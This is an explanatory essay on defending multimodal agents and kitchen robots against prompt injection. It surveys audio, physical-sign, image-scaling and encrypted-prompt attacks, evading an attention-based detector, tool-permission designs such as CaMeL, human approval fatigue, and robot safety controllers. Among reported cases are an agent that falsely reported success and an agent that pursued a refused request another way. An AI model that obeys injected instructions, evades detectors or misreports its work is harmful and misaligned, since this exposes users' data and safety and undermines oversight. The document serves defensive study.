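Some hostile audio reaches the model as a file, so checks at the microphone cannot catch it. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, or an agent might fetch a clip from a web page by itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method for altering such files. It adds a disturbance shaped like a room's natural echo and tunes it until the model produces the attacker's chosen response.

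Because an attacker does not know what the user will ask, Chen and colleagues tuned each 15-second clip on 100 instructions and tested it on 100 others. They attacked 13 open models, most with seven to nine billion parameters, and tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour, from falsely reporting that the audio was empty to misusing software tools. Average success ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the misbehaviour. One model, SpeechGPT, largely resisted the attacks. It represents all sound with only 1,000 distinct tokens, which leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustment but also discards detail that a better audio model would keep.

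Tuning an attack requires access to the model's parameters, which companies selling closed models do not publish. But attacks tuned on open models also worked on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI, getting them to misuse tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. Chen and colleagues used signal measurements to judge how well the disturbance was hidden and did not ask listeners. They also used only clips that had already worked on the local model, so these rates overstate what an attacker could expect from an untested clip, though an attacker who can test clips on a local model would make the same selection before sending one.

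Longer recordings weaken the attack but don't eliminate it. When the altered 15 seconds were part of a ten-minute clip, the success rate against the smallest model fell to 58%. Doubling the altered part to 30 seconds brought the rate back up to 89%.

Chen and colleagues then tried a series of defences.

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning examples in the prompt | Nothing, since it only instructs the model | Success fell by less than 7 points for most misbehaviours |
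| Self-check | The model's own answer | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Distorting the recording | Change in the model's output probabilities | Area under the curve below 0.6 |
| Masking parts of the audio | Change in the model's output probabilities | Area under the curve 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Attention-based detector | The model's internal weighting of audio and instructions | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |

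The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing scores 0.5. Distortion is the classic preprocessing test. A program resamples, filters or coarsens the recording and checks whether the model's output changes much, since a finely tuned attack should break more easily than ordinary speech. An echo survives distortion fairly well, which probably explains the poor score. The comparison is a little unfair to the distortion method, which was designed to measure changes in a speech recogniser's transcript. Many of these models produce no transcript, so Chen and colleagues had to use output probabilities instead, and those proved unstable.

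The self-check failed for a different reason. If the attack makes the model reply that it can't help, the reply looks like an ordinary refusal, and the model doesn't flag it.

Only the last detector worked well. To produce the attacker's response, the model has to give the hostile audio unusual weight relative to the user's instruction, and a simple classifier can detect that shift. Chen and colleagues then weakened the attack's pull on the model's attention to evade the detector, which lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector's precision fell to 0.90, meaning that 90% of its alarms were real, and its recall fell to 0.69, meaning that it missed nearly a third of attacks.

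Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test recordings were hostile, a precision of 0.98 implies a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. If only one recording in a thousand were hostile, the same detector would raise about twenty false alarms for every attack it detected.

The successful detector reads the network's internal state, which a firm that rents a closed model usually can't do, and it runs only after the model has processed the recording. AudioHijack therefore only partly supports defending at earlier layers. The models did little to protect themselves, even when warned, but the available preprocessing tools did hardly better than chance.

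### Words in the scene

A stranger can feed text into a multimodal system by leaving it in view of the camera. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed instructions on ordinary objects such as signs and bags, without knowing what the user would ask or having any contact with the system. Across ten models, 70% to 98% of their attacks succeeded in simulated homes and streets. More than 80% succeeded on a ground vehicle with a real camera, even when distance, lighting and motion blur varied. Burbano and colleagues optimised the wording and look of signs aimed at drones and cars. Their attacks had success rates of 95.5% on a simulated drone that tracks objects, 81.8% on a driving system and at least 87% on a small robotic vehicle.

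Software can read the text in each frame and block or blank out anything that resembles a command. This stops the crude version of the attack, but a kitchen robot needs to read the labels on medicine bottles and the markings on the stove. It should also obey a "wet floor" sign, even though a stranger wrote it. The filter could also block legitimate instructions from the owner, such as a note on the fridge saying to throw out the milk.

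An attack's success doesn't depend on its wording alone. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a driving system that had correctly stopped for pedestrians stayed stopped when shown a sign reading "Proceed", but the same word in slightly different colours made it proceed. Their attacks also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a filter would need to read at least as many languages as the model does.

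Some images carry an instruction without any words, so software that extracts text can't detect it. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles in which a model interpreted a cat followed by a document as the command "cat", which displays a file. A trash can and a document led it to delete a file. NVIDIA demonstrates the attack but gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how often it would work against an agent busy with another task. It is still worrying, because models that are better at solving picture puzzles will also be better at solving an attacker's.

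### Preprocessing that creates the instruction

Preprocessing can introduce an attack as well as remove one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) presents photographs that look harmless at full size and contain an instruction once software has shrunk them. Each pixel of the smaller picture is a weighted sum of nearby pixels in the original:

$$y_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

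One common method of shrinking an image computes each new pixel as a weighted average of sixteen original pixels, a few of which have most of the weight. An attacker who alters only those few can greatly change the small image while barely changing the large one.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, used such a picture against Google's Gemini command-line tool, which had been set up to approve calls to outside services without asking. When the user uploaded the image, the software shrank it, and the model followed the hidden text and emailed the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Vertex AI Studio. Vertex AI Studio's interface displays the full-size picture rather than the shrunken copy sent to the model, so even a careful user would not have been checking the model's input. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI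 Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk, extends the warning to audio transformations and other preprocessing steps.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to hide text. The letters form a coarse pattern under the fine detail of a generated busy scene, such as dense foliage or woven cloth. An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.8% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 and 5.6% at 336. The danger is therefore mostly confined to systems that shrink images drastically.

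Standard clean-up had almost no effect on these pictures. In a separate test, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 67% to 69% succeeded after compression, blurring, resampling or random masking. Blurring probably failed because it removes fine detail, and the fine detail concealed the letters. Blurring an image before shrinking it should help against the pixel-level trick that Trail of Bits used, because it mixes the chosen pixels with their neighbours. A single filter used for both attacks may therefore weaken one and leave the other untouched.

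Zhao and colleagues had more success by comparing each image with reduced copies of itself. Their detector, ScaleGuard, reads the full-size image and nine copies, made at three sizes with three methods, and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the original. It cut attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after one round in which the attacker trained against it. It rejected none of 110 clean images, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. ScaleGuard needs ten readings per image, so a camera producing thirty frames a second would require three hundred readings a second. Zhao and colleagues do not report how long the readings take.

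One round of adaptation is a weak test. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used an automated attacker that repeatedly revised its images in response to the target's behaviour. Its success rate reached 84.5%, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed images. They recommend the same kind of multi-scale comparison, but nobody has yet tested this attacker against ScaleGuard.

Trail of Bits prefers to remove the problem by not shrinking images at all, limiting the size of uploads, and showing the user exactly what the model receives. The first two measures suit an office assistant. Nobody will preview the frames from a robot's camera, but the camera is also a poor route for an attack that depends on individual pixels, because distance and viewing angle would scramble them. The more likely route to the kitchen robot is a product photo on the shop's website.

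Models can also recover hidden text without acting on it. When Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but acted on it in only 4%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline. GPT-4o acted on it in 3.7% of cases.

### Instructions that do not exist yet

A filter can judge content only in the form it receives. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* described an attack that exploits this limit. The attacker puts an encrypted instruction on a web page with a request to decrypt it. A filter scanning the page finds a block of meaningless characters. The model then decrypts the block with its own code-running tool, and the instruction appears as output from a trusted tool.

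According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, when a user asked Grok to examine such a page, it sent the user's session data and conversation history to the attacker without warning or asking for approval. In Gemini, where the user supplied the encrypted text, the method produced material that the safety filters normally suppress. Gemini also encrypted its answer, so the output filter could not recognise the material. Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI in June and had received no reply when it published. The attack still worked on Grok at that point but had become less successful against Gemini, for reasons Adversa could not determine.

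A filter with a longer list of forbidden phrases would still miss an encrypted instruction, because well-encrypted text looks random to anyone who hasn't decrypted it. To read the instruction, the filter would have to run the attacker's decryption code, and an attacker could then write code that behaves differently when the filter runs it. Blocking everything that looks encrypted would also block digital signatures and many ordinary attachments.

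A more promising repair is to scan again later. The builder can treat the output of the code-running tool as new, untrusted input and pass it through the same filter as the original page. That would catch this attack if the filter recognises the plain text, but not NVIDIA's picture puzzles, because the model decodes those in its own reasoning and the instruction never passes a point where a filter could read it. The rescaling attacks are easier to deal with. The shrunken image exists as a file before it reaches the model, so an engineer only has to put the filter after the last transformation instead of before the first.

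### Which attacks only these layers can catch

The sensor layer should handle ultrasonic commands, laser commands and false lidar echoes, because later stages don't receive the physical evidence of these attacks. That evidence is the carrier tone, a voice registered by only one microphone, or a lidar object that is missing from the camera image. A model that receives a clean recording of a plausible command cannot detect that a laser delivered it. The model might still flag the command as unusual, and a spending cap might still block the purchase, but neither would identify the attack or stop the attacker from trying another command.

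Both preprocessing and the model can deal with overlapping speech. Separation software currently does it better than the models do, though a model trained on recordings with labelled speakers might catch up. Image-rescaling problems belong to preprocessing, because preprocessing causes them and careful engineering can eliminate them. Camera and lidar will both confirm that a printed sign is a real object, so a component that understands the scene has to decide whether to obey it. No preprocessing check tested so far reliably stops AudioHijack.

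Even the best sensors and preprocessing cannot stop a dangerous request that really comes from the owner. The owner who asks for the hot pan to be carried past the toddler is a live speaker with a known voice, using ordinary frequencies, so the request passes the checks at these layers. A jailbreak spoken by the owner passes for the same reason.

Within their range, though, some sensor checks are unusually good value. A microphone that filters out ultrasound produces no false alarms on human speech, because no one speaks in ultrasound, and it keeps working when the supplier replaces the model. In a robot that moves, the lidar check most deserves funding, because the controller meant to stop the arm before it reaches the toddler may take the toddler's position from the same sensor.

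## The case for limiting what tools the model may use

Supporters of tool permissions assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, because a plausible command in the owner's voice passes every check at the sensor and even a well-trained model obeys a small share of planted instructions. They therefore use ordinary program code to limit what a fooled model can do. The rule that blocks the kitchen robot's gift-card order can be a few lines long, and it doesn't take the stranger's words as input. The five-person firm can read such a rule, test it in an afternoon and keep it when the supplier replaces the model.

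### Narrow permissions, checked on every call

The oldest principle for limiting tools is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A robot clearing a table doesn't need the owner's shopping account, so the account can stay locked until the owner asks for a purchase. Builders are often tempted to give the agent the owner's login instead, which lets it do everything the owner can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Narrow access takes upkeep, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

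A shop typically checks a login once, at the start of a session. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a check that runs before every call. The builder gives the agent a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits, such as the permitted payees and the largest permitted payment. Software around the model holds each call until a policy program has compared it with the passport:

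$$\text{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \to (D, L)$$

Here $T$ is the call with its arguments, $P$ the passport and $\Pi$ the rules for that kind of action. The program returns a decision $D$ and a signed log entry $L$. It contains no language model, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. If the passport has expired or no rule covers the call, the program denies the call. A check takes about a twentieth of a second.

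Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, tested it in a public contest where players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. Under the strictest policy they failed in all 879, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the agent could not have made a legitimate transfer either. The 879 failures are evidence that players couldn't talk their way around the check, but they don't show that a useful agent can be equally safe. The sessions in which players convinced the model that a transfer was urgent and authorised are more telling, because the check still refused the transfer when the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list.

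Because the program judges each call separately, an attacker can split a large theft into small payments. With a cap of 30 euros per order, the robot can still place ten orders, so the firm also needs a daily cap. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in a later version.

Typed action contracts put the limits inside the application that carries out the action. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) have the application publish a list of actions the current user may perform. Each action has a contract that specifies its required fields, the permission it needs and the tests its values must pass. The model can propose an action from the list, but the application validates and executes it. If a name matches two customers, the application returns both and asks which one the user meant.

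In 25 trials on a working business application, the full system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe actions. With safety layers switched off, the model completed only 17. The limits helped because the model could use precise error messages to correct its mistakes. Without them, it retried blindly or falsely reported success. In two of the unrestricted trials, the model changed the wrong record. Ordinary permissions missed both errors because the user was allowed to make the change and the request was well formed. Twenty-five trials is a small number, but changing the wrong record is a familiar kind of error.

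### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A spending cap treats an order the same way whether it came from the owner or from a spam email. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, records where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works before adding to it. If the owner types, "Order the olive oil my sister recommended in her email," the request comes from the owner, but the choice of oil comes from the email.

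A planning model receives that sentence and does not see the email. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = read_email(sender="sister")
oil = ask_reader("Which olive oil does she recommend?", email)
order(product=oil, quantity=1)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and who may read it. For the second line, it passes the email to another model, which has no tools and can only answer the question. The interpreter stores the answer as "oil" and tags it as derived from the email. Before placing the order, it runs a policy, a small function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

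Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to buy gift cards and send them to a stranger. The reading model may well follow it, but it can't add a line to the program or change the delivery address. The most it can do is return "gift card" when the program requests an oil. Separating the two models would not prevent that substitution, which is why CaMeL also needs the tags and policies. The firm could write a policy that accepts a product name taken from an email only if the product is a grocery.

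*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which opens or closes a whole channel. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, a fooled agent can still send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises the choice of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to prove where information can flow. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines every path through the planned program before it runs and can reject a plan that, for example, takes a drastic step without first getting approval.

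### What planning blind costs

A planner that cannot look at the data makes more mistakes. Researchers usually measure this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attacks planted in the material that the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The paper was testing a competitor, and the adapter may have caused some of the failures.

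Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AutoDojo*, using an automated attacker that revised its injections according to what had worked. Of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. Progent, a less strict system that restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. It cut the adaptive attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%. A firm could reasonably prefer Progent for buying groceries and CaMeL for making bank transfers.

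CaMeL lowers task completion less with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL ran without any policies, so a real deployment would also lose whatever tasks its policies block. In a separate security test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. For that model, the paper found a lower completion rate and no security benefit, although it cautions that stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing.

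Some requests can't be planned without reading outside content. If the owner tells the robot to "do everything on the list on the fridge", the actions depend on the list. These requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more precise request. The robot could read the list aloud and ask the owner to choose, which is safer but much less convenient.

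### The invitation that opened the windows

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for builders who don't want to redesign their agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads spam, can access the whole inbox and can send messages, so a spammer could get it to forward the inbox. The builder can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping private data out of its reach, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

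A kitchen robot has all three properties almost all the time. Its microphone and camera take in whatever is within range, and its arm is both a sensitive system and a way to change things, so the builder can't separate those two properties as an office could. The rule is more useful for the shopping account, where purchases could run in a fresh session that contains only what the owner typed.

An attack on Google's Gemini assistant shows what can happen when nobody enforces a limit on the tools a model may use. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent a calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, then opened the apartment's windows when the user later thanked it. Other versions of the attack switched on the boiler or the lights. The attacker needed only the user's email address and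 a calendar that accepted the invitation.

Gemini already had two relevant restrictions. Only a coordinating model could start the specialised agents for calendar, email or home devices, and each agent's working context was private. But the calendar agent's output, including the hidden instruction, went back to the coordinator. The instruction was to wait for an ordinary word of thanks from the user before calling the home agent, so the call came in a later turn and appeared to follow from something the user had typed.

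The system lacked a rule that the assistant may not start another agent after a tool has brought in outside data. Nassi and colleagues propose this rule, with user confirmation to let legitimate cases through. The rule has to last for the whole conversation, because a check that reset with each message would have found nothing suspicious in "thank you". CaMeL should also have stopped the attack, since its planner would have seen only a word of thanks, which gives no reason to write a line about windows. Both defences can inconvenience users. Someone who asks for the day's appointments and then wants the heating on before the last one ends would have to confirm a harmless request.

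Google responded by requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of safeguards, including their rule, would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They based this estimate on scores for the skill and equipment an attacker would then need, not on new attacks.

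### When the request itself has two authors

CaMeL depends on the user's prompt being trustworthy, an assumption that Nikolaou and colleagues state explicitly. This is reasonable for a typed sentence. In the kitchen, however, the microphone picks up the owner's and the stranger's voices together, and ordinary transcription may turn them into a single request to clear the table, order five gift cards and carry the pan into the hall. The planner would include all three steps in its program. The interpreter would then tag the gift cards as the owner's choice, and a policy that checks origins would allow the order.

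Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the same failure in text. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In their security test, attacks on separately protected agents succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, and every success was of this kind. The rate fell to zero when they sent instructions and data through separate channels and had the interpreter reject any instruction containing text from a tool.

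That repair works because software knows the source of each piece of text before combining them. A microphone combines the voices first. Cautious labelling doesn't solve the problem either. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a value calculated from several others takes the least trusted label among them:

$$\mathrm{prov}(y)=\max_i \,\mathrm{prov}(x_i)$$

where a higher value of $\mathrm{prov}$ means less trust. Under this rule, one unknown voice makes the whole recording untrusted, and the planner has no request left to plan from. The robot would stop taking orders whenever the television was on.

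Defenders of permissions can answer that speech should not count as proof of identity. The robot could accept spoken requests for anything cheap and reversible, and send the rest to the owner's phone for approval. It could also separate the voices, plan from the owner's track and treat the other track as data, as CaMeL does with an email, but errors in the separation software would then affect the plan. A flat cap on spending avoids those errors, but it also stops the owner from making a large purchase by voice. The reply therefore holds, but it gives up the most refined part of the design. For a voice-controlled robot, simple limits and a second channel provide most of the protection, and records of origin help mainly with emails, web pages and other material that comes with its source attached.

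### Clicks that could mean anything

When an agent sends an order directly to a shop's software, the order has named fields that a rule can check. Many agents instead operate a screen, as a person would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at given coordinates could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is displayed there. A rule that only permits or forbids clicking must therefore either allow all of these or disable the agent.

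One reply is to apply the rule at the point where the action regains a definite meaning. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, a system that inspects the requests a browser sends to websites. It uses a map of each site to translate those requests into named actions, and blocks any that aren't explicitly allowed. In a test, it stopped all 12 simulated injections. Foerster and colleagues object that desktop programs and system dialogs have no equivalent stream of requests to intercept.

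Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to the screen. The planner, which never sees the screen, writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A separate vision model identifies what is there and where to click. These plans average 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. Reaching the higher figure in practice would require someone to pick out the successful plan, since an agent that has bought the wrong thing can't simply try again.

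The design prevents a web page from adding steps to the plan, but an attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code blocked only some versions of the attack, and altered pixels in an advertisement also got past a second vision model. A robot's plan would have similar branches. If it includes "if the pan is cold, carry it", anyone who can make a hot pan look cold can get the robot to carry it.

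### People who approve almost everything

Most permission systems send difficult cases to a person, which makes the person part of the safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. A test that Hyrax, a software blog, attributes to Anthropic is better evidence. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A kitchen robot that asked its owner to approve 40 requests a day would reach fifty prompts on the second day.

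Other studies suggest why people miss so much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 users read prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the effect. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from pursuing it another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

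Anthropic let the classifier decide, and reports that automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. This seems right as a practical choice for coding, but it partly concedes the argument to those who would rely on the model for safety, because a trained classifier is less predictable than ordinary code and an attacker can search for inputs it misclassifies.

Defenders who want to keep the person involved would ask fewer and better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request approval for a whole plan instead of each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them, though a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people who were offered narrower grants, such as permission to email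 only one company's addresses, chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone and saving the strongest warnings for those that can't. The kitchen robot, for example, could buy groceries under the cap without asking, but send one clear question to the owner's phone before buying five gift cards.

The same phone could display "carry pan to hall", and a busy owner who wants the stove cleared might reasonably approve it. The danger depends on how hot the oil is and where the toddler is, and the call includes neither. The firm could add a temperature field to the contract, but the robot would still have to measure the pan, and the toddler may walk into the robot's path after the owner presses "yes".

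## The case for hard limits on physical action

Robot engineers would put the safety burden on the controller between the model and the motors, because it keeps checking commands after the robot has started to move. It can run hundreds of times a second and compare each command with the latest measured distance to the nearest person. The arm must not strike anyone, regardless of what a stranger says through the window or how the model interprets it.

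This requirement is much easier to define precisely than "refuse harmful requests". Distance, speed and force are measurable, so an engineer can write the rule as an inequality and prove that a small program enforces it for every command the model could issue. Companies that have supplied factories for decades also sell much of the equipment the five-person firm needs, such as motor drives with a built-in speed limit and laser scanners that stop a machine when someone comes close.

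### Force, speed and stopping distance

A robot arm can detect a collision from a sudden rise in the torque at its joints, and then stop. By that point it has already hit someone, so a force limit needs a speed limit that keeps the first blow small. Suppose the moving part of the arm has mass $m$, and the body part it hits gives way like a spring of stiffness $c$. At the moment of greatest force, the spring has absorbed all the arm's energy of motion:

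$$\tfrac12 m v^2=\frac{F^2}{2c}\quad\text{so}\quad v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{mc}}$$

With a moving mass of 4 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons, the arm may travel at up to 0.44 m/s. If it picks up a 4 kg pot, the speed limit falls to 0.31 m/s, so the controller has to take the load into account.

Engineers can take force limits from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. As Feng and colleagues explain, it tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. It was written for adult workers, so a robot that shares a kitchen with a toddler needs lower limits. Pressure needs its own limit because a knife concentrates a modest force on a thin edge. A robot arm can stay within all these limits and still injure someone, for example by slowly pouring hot oil on them.

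A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects someone too close. Unlike an emergency stop, it doesn't depend on a person pressing a button. The robot can cut power to the motors at once, brake first and then cut power, or brake and hold its position with the power on. For a robot carrying a pan of oil, holding position is usually best, because a gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop the pan if the power were cut. But holding position requires the motors and their electronics to still be working.

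Stopping also takes distance. If the controller needs a reaction time $\tau$ and the arm brakes at a rate $a$, the arm travels

$$D = v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it comes to rest. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², that is 22.5 cm and takes 0.35 seconds. A toddler approaching at 1 m/s covers another 35 cm in that time. The scanner must therefore trigger the stop when the two are at least 57.5 cm apart, plus an allowance for measurement error.

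### A barrier in one dimension

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually instead of stopping it at a fixed line. Take a robot moving straight towards a stationary person at distance $d$, with a minimum distance of 0.5 m. Define the remaining margin as

$$h = d-0.5$$

The robot is safe as long as $h$ is not negative. Since the person is standing still, the margin shrinks at exactly the robot's speed, so $\dot h=-v$. The barrier condition lets the margin shrink no faster than in proportion to its size:

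$$\dot h \ge -k\,h \quad\text{which means}\quad v \le k\,(d-0.5)$$

A robot that always moves at the limit has a margin of $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$ after time $t$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. Any robot that obeys the rule has at least that much margin, so if it starts more than half a metre away, it never comes closer than half a metre.

With $k$ set to 1 per second, the rule allows 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. Moving at the limit, the robot takes 2.3 seconds to get from 1.5 m to 0.6 m. The controller passes on the lower of the model's proposed speed and the limit. If the model proposes 0.8 m/s at 0.9 m, the motors receive 0.4 m/s. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, so it holds whether the model is well trained, badly trained or under a stranger's influence.

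The limit assumes that the motors can brake hard enough. A robot following it has to slow down at a rate of $k^2(d-0.5)$, which is 1 m/s² at 1.5 m when $k$ is 1. If $k$ is 3, the robot may approach at 3 m/s from the same distance but must then brake at 9 m/s², close to the acceleration of free fall, and a household robot would probably tip over. With several joints, the rule becomes an inequality involving all their speeds, and a small program repeatedly finds the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed. *VLSA*, which called for explicit constraints during motion, uses barriers of this kind with vision-language-action models.

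The guarantee also weakens when the person moves. If someone walks towards the robot at speed $w$, the robot's limit becomes $k(d-0.5)-w$. At a distance of 1 m and a walking speed of 1 m/s, the limit is −0.5 m/s, so the robot would have to back away, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. The controller can keep the robot from driving into a toddler, but can't always prevent a collision if the toddler runs at the robot.

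A false distance reading is worse, because it can cause the robot itself to hit someone. If the sensor reports $d+e$ instead of $d$, the controller enforces

$$v \le k\,(d+e-0.5)$$

and the robot stops only at $0.5-e$ metres. A reading that is 30 cm too long brings it to within 20 cm of the person. If the reading is stuck at 1.5 m, the limit stays at 1.0 m/s all the way, and a robot that starts 1.5 m away can hit the person after a second and a half. The program has made no error, since it kept the rule for the distance it received.

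The guarantee depends on the distance measurement. If engineers know that the measurement error can't exceed some value $E$, they can subtract $E$ from every reading and restore the guarantee. This works for ordinary sensor noise, but not against an attacker who can make the error as large as necessary. Feng and colleagues list impaired obstacle detection among the effects of lidar spoofing.

### Letting an unverified controller drive

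Nobody can currently prove that a large vision-language-action model will always move an arm safely. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use such a controller anyway. It has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple safety controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

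In normal operation, the complex controller moves the robot. If the system is about to leave a set of safe conditions, the decision module hands control to the safety controller (*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, 2018). The module can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable again (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

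The safety controller needs a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. A fighter aircraft about to hit the ground cannot stop, so the automatic system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes performs a fixed roll and pull. A kitchen robot could brake, keep the pan level and hold still.

Deciding when to switch is harder than designing the manoeuvre. The arm in the stopping example needs 22.5 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so the decision module has to switch while the arm is still at least 72.5 cm from the person to preserve the half-metre gap. If it switches much earlier, the robot will keep stopping in a small kitchen. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge. Its method, designed for autonomous vehicles, repeatedly calculates everywhere the vehicle could reach in the near future. It switches if that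 region touches an obstacle or overlaps with the region another vehicle could reach.

Simplex also lets a firm that rents its model upgrade the complex controller safely. The supplier can release a new model every few weeks without invalidating the proof about the safety controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argued that such protection was becoming more important as controllers came to include machine learning.

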